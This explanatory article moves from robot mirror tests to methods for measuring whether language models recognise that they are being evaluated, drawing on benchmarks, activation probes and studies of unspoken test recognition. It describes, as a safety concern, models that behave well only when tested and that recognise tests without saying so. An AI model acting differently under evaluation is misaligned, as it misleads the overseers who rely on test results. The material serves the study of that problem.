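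Lanillos and colleagues placed the robot in ten random positions before the mirror and ran the test ten times in each. It classified the reflection as itself in all 100 runs. They then put it in front of a similar robot that made the same movements after random delays, and in front of a person who tried to copy it. It classified both as something other than itself. But the robot would mistake another agent for itself if that agent moved in perfect synchrony with it.

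The conditions were easy in some respects, because the arm was always visible and the program could follow only one moving patch. Lanillos and colleagues do not claim that the robot is conscious of itself, and they acknowledged in 2020 that robots could not yet pass the original test. Their robot had not learned to connect what it saw in the mirror with its sense of touch, so it had no way to find a mark on its own body. The perfect result on one version of the mirror test does not contradict the expected failure on the other, because matching movements and finding a mark are different abilities. More trials would not remove the difference.

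A much simpler robot could also appear to pass. In the blog post *Robot know thyself*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2012) imagines a robot that stores a picture of itself. Software compares the picture with the image from the robot's camera, and if they match, the robot lights a lamp or makes a sound to signal "that's me!" Engineers could easily build this robot, but few people would call it self-aware.

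The table shows how Winfield's robot and the TIAGo would respond to other situations. Lanillos and colleagues tested or discussed the TIAGo's responses to the first, fourth and fifth situations. The remaining entries are predictions based on how the two programs work.

| What the robot faces | Robot that compares pictures | Robot that compares movements |
|---|---|---|
| Its reflection | Itself | Itself |
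| Its reflection after someone repaints it | Not itself | Itself |
| A photograph of itself | Itself | Not itself |
| A robot of the same model, moving at other times | Itself | Not itself |
| A person moving in perfect synchrony with it | Not itself | Itself |

An ordinary mirror test covers only the first row, where the robots do the same thing for different reasons. Winfield therefore concludes that testers have to examine a robot's internal mechanism. The tests in the other rows would distinguish the robots without anyone reading their programs, but a tester who knows the mechanism will think of those tests sooner, as with the two hospital kiosks.

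Winfield also argues that no single test is enough, because self-awareness, like intelligence, is not one thing that robots have more or less of. His minimal definition requires a system to monitor some internal property and respond appropriately when it changes. A robot that goes to recharge when its battery runs low meets this definition, even if it has no camera and cannot attempt a mirror test. A robot that uses a continuously updated model of itself to try out actions in simulation would have a higher level of self-awareness. When a reader pointed out that a cuckoo clock might qualify as minimally self-aware, Winfield agreed that the definition probably needed tightening.

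### Questions for language models

Benchmarks for language models differ first in what they count as awareness. AwareBench, an early example from 2024, defines it as a model's ability to understand itself as an AI model and to show social intelligence. It tests five areas: capability, mission, emotion, culture and perspective. The survey *AI Awareness* divides the subject into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. A model that knows a lot about cultural customs would gain marks in one of AwareBench's five areas, but this knowledge would cover only part of one category in the survey. The model's overall awareness could therefore look quite different under the two schemes, even if neither contained a mistake.

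Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated, is narrower and makes a better comparison. It matters for safety because a model that behaves well only during tests would mislead the people who rely on the results. The Situational Awareness Dataset, another set of questions from 2024, covers several aspects of a model's knowledge about itself, and Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that one part of it tests evaluation awareness. Researchers have measured this ability by asking models directly, by looking for spontaneous remarks and by examining internal activity.

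In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define evaluation awareness as the capability to tell evaluation from deployment (ordinary use), and they test it with direct questions. They gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. After each record, they asked the model questions such as whether the interaction was probably part of a benchmark. A record's score is the proportion of questions to which the model answered "evaluation".

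They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation record scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment record. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two evaluation records score 0.8 and 0.4 and two deployment records score 0.6 and 0.2. The evaluation record scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest.

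Asking a model about evaluations may make it suspect that it is being evaluated. If the question raised every score in the example by 0.1, the order would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. But if it raised only the lowest deployment score, from 0.2 to 0.5, the AUROC would fall to 0.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AUROC gives only partial protection against this effect. They also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

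When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind records from SWE-bench and GDPval, two benchmarks of practical work, its scores were between 0 and 0.05, but they were above 0.89 when the question was about the origin of the same records. Both sets of answers are defensible, because a software problem may have a practical purpose and still reach the model through a benchmark. The two questions therefore measure slightly different things, even though both seem to be about evaluation.

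A second problem looks more like bias. Models rated conversations produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like deployment than those produced by other models, by an average of 0.155 on the scale from 0 to 1. Which model wrote a record accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when it should have accounted for none. A researcher who drew most deployment records from one company's models could therefore change the ranking of the models under test.

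### Remarks and internal activity

Models sometimes comment on a test unprompted. *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* (Goldowsky-Dill, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recalls that Claude 3 Opus, when asked to find a fact about pizza toppings in a pile of unrelated documents, suggested that someone might have inserted it "to test if I was paying attention". Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests for scheming. Such remarks show a model's tendency to mention a test, so a model that makes none may still have recognised one.

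In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared remarks with internal activity in six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Tim Tian Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. The researchers averaged the differences in a model's internal activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along it. At the best layer of each model, these scores separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

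The same models rarely mentioned tests. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers per model to prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and had GPT-5.4 rate them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3. GPT-5.4 rated at least 93.9% of each model's answers 0. For Nemotron3-49B, the internal scores reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers, but GPT-5.4 rated only 0.17% of its answers above 0.

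Those two figures are compatible because an AUROC measures how well scores separate two groups, whereas 0.17% is a frequency. Heidari and colleagues made a fairer comparison by checking whether prompts with more test-like internal scores also produced more remarks. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no higher than with random directions.

This is weaker evidence of a separation than it first appears to be. When nearly every answer has the same rating, even a perfect link cannot produce a high correlation. If a fraction q of answers receive a rating above 0, and we treat all those ratings as equal, the highest possible rank correlation is

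√(3q(1 − q))

For Olmo3-32B, which made the most remarks, q is 0.061 and the maximum is about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, the maximum is only 0.07. All the prompts in this comparison came from a test, and a measure that easily distinguishes test prompts from other prompts may still be poor at ranking test prompts against each other.

Heidari and colleagues also found that internal activity can influence remarks. When they shifted Qwen3-8B's activity towards the "evaluator" side, its average rating rose by about 1.5 points out of 3. However, the internal signal usually occurs without the remarks.

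Anthropic has looked for unspoken recognition with a different method, which translates a model's internal activity into English. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview believed they were being tested more often than their outputs showed. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the translations indicated this belief on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

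Notes on Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview by hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, break the results down by conversation turn. Internal activity alone suggested awareness in 6.5% of turns, and the model's words alone did so in 0.8%. A further 9.4% were unclear and 83.0% showed no awareness, which leaves about 0.3% in which both methods could have detected it. The internal method found more cases, but it did not flag every turn that the model's words did. Either the translations of internal activity missed some genuine recognition, or the model sometimes mentioned a test without the internal state that the method looks for.

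### Several figures for one model

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran several tests on 37 open models. The table gives AUROC values for four of them. For the first column, the models classified ordinary chat records. For the second, the researchers separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual messages. The third column is based on internal activity on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

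| Model | Chat records | Format controlled | Internal activity, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 | 0.707 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 0.667 | 0.541 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 0.675 | 0.459 | 0.727 |

The drop from the first column to the second suggests that these models had mostly been recognising what a benchmark looks like. A real request written as a multiple-choice question misled them. The first column is therefore a biased measure of whether a model recognises a test's purpose.

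The figures in the third column are higher, but they come from different questions and from the best of many layers for each model. Averaged over all layers, the figure for Gemma2-9B-Instruct is only 0.480. The format-controlled prompts allow a better comparison, because the researchers also measured this model's internal activity on them. The AUROC was 0.508 for its answers and 0.718 for its best layer. Choosing the best layer still inflates the internal figure, but the model's internal activity seems to have contained information about the prompts' purpose that its answers did not reflect.

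### Telling a different definition from a faulty test

Noise weakens the correlation between two tests even when they measure the same thing. Psychologists allow for this with the formula

r = ρ√(r₁r₂)

where r is the correlation we observe, ρ (rho) is the correlation we would observe without noise, and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the tests. A test's reliability is roughly how well its results agree with each other when we repeat it. If two tests measure exactly the same attribute but each has a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation will be only 0.5. If both have a reliability of 0.8 and we observe a correlation of 0.1, then ρ is about 0.13, and noise cannot be the main reason for the disagreement.

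Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found that only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Models' success at classifying chat records correlated at −0.18 with their success on the format-controlled prompts and at −0.11 with internal activity. They conclude that evaluation awareness is not a single capability.

The conclusion is plausible, but noise may explain some of the disagreement. With about 35 models, an observed correlation of −0.11 is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.2. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation without noise could be nearly 0.5. The results make it unlikely that the tests measure exactly the same thing, but repeated runs of each test would show how different they really are.

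Repetition does not reveal bias, because a biased test can give the same wrong answer every time. Changing only the suspected cause can reveal it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this with a measure of internal activity. After the usual training, the measure classified 94.5% of real requests in benchmark format as evaluations. Training it on examples in which format and purpose varied independently reduced this error rate to 7.2%. The definition did not change, so the original errors came from a fault in the test.

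No such correction will make a count of remarks agree with a measure of recognition. If a model recognises every test and mentions none of them, an accurate count of its remarks gives 0% and an accurate measure of recognition gives 100%. Evaluators therefore have to decide which result matters for their purpose. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. If the model had recognised the tests just as often without saying so, the results would have been just as unreliable, but an evaluator who counted only remarks would have had no reason to decline.
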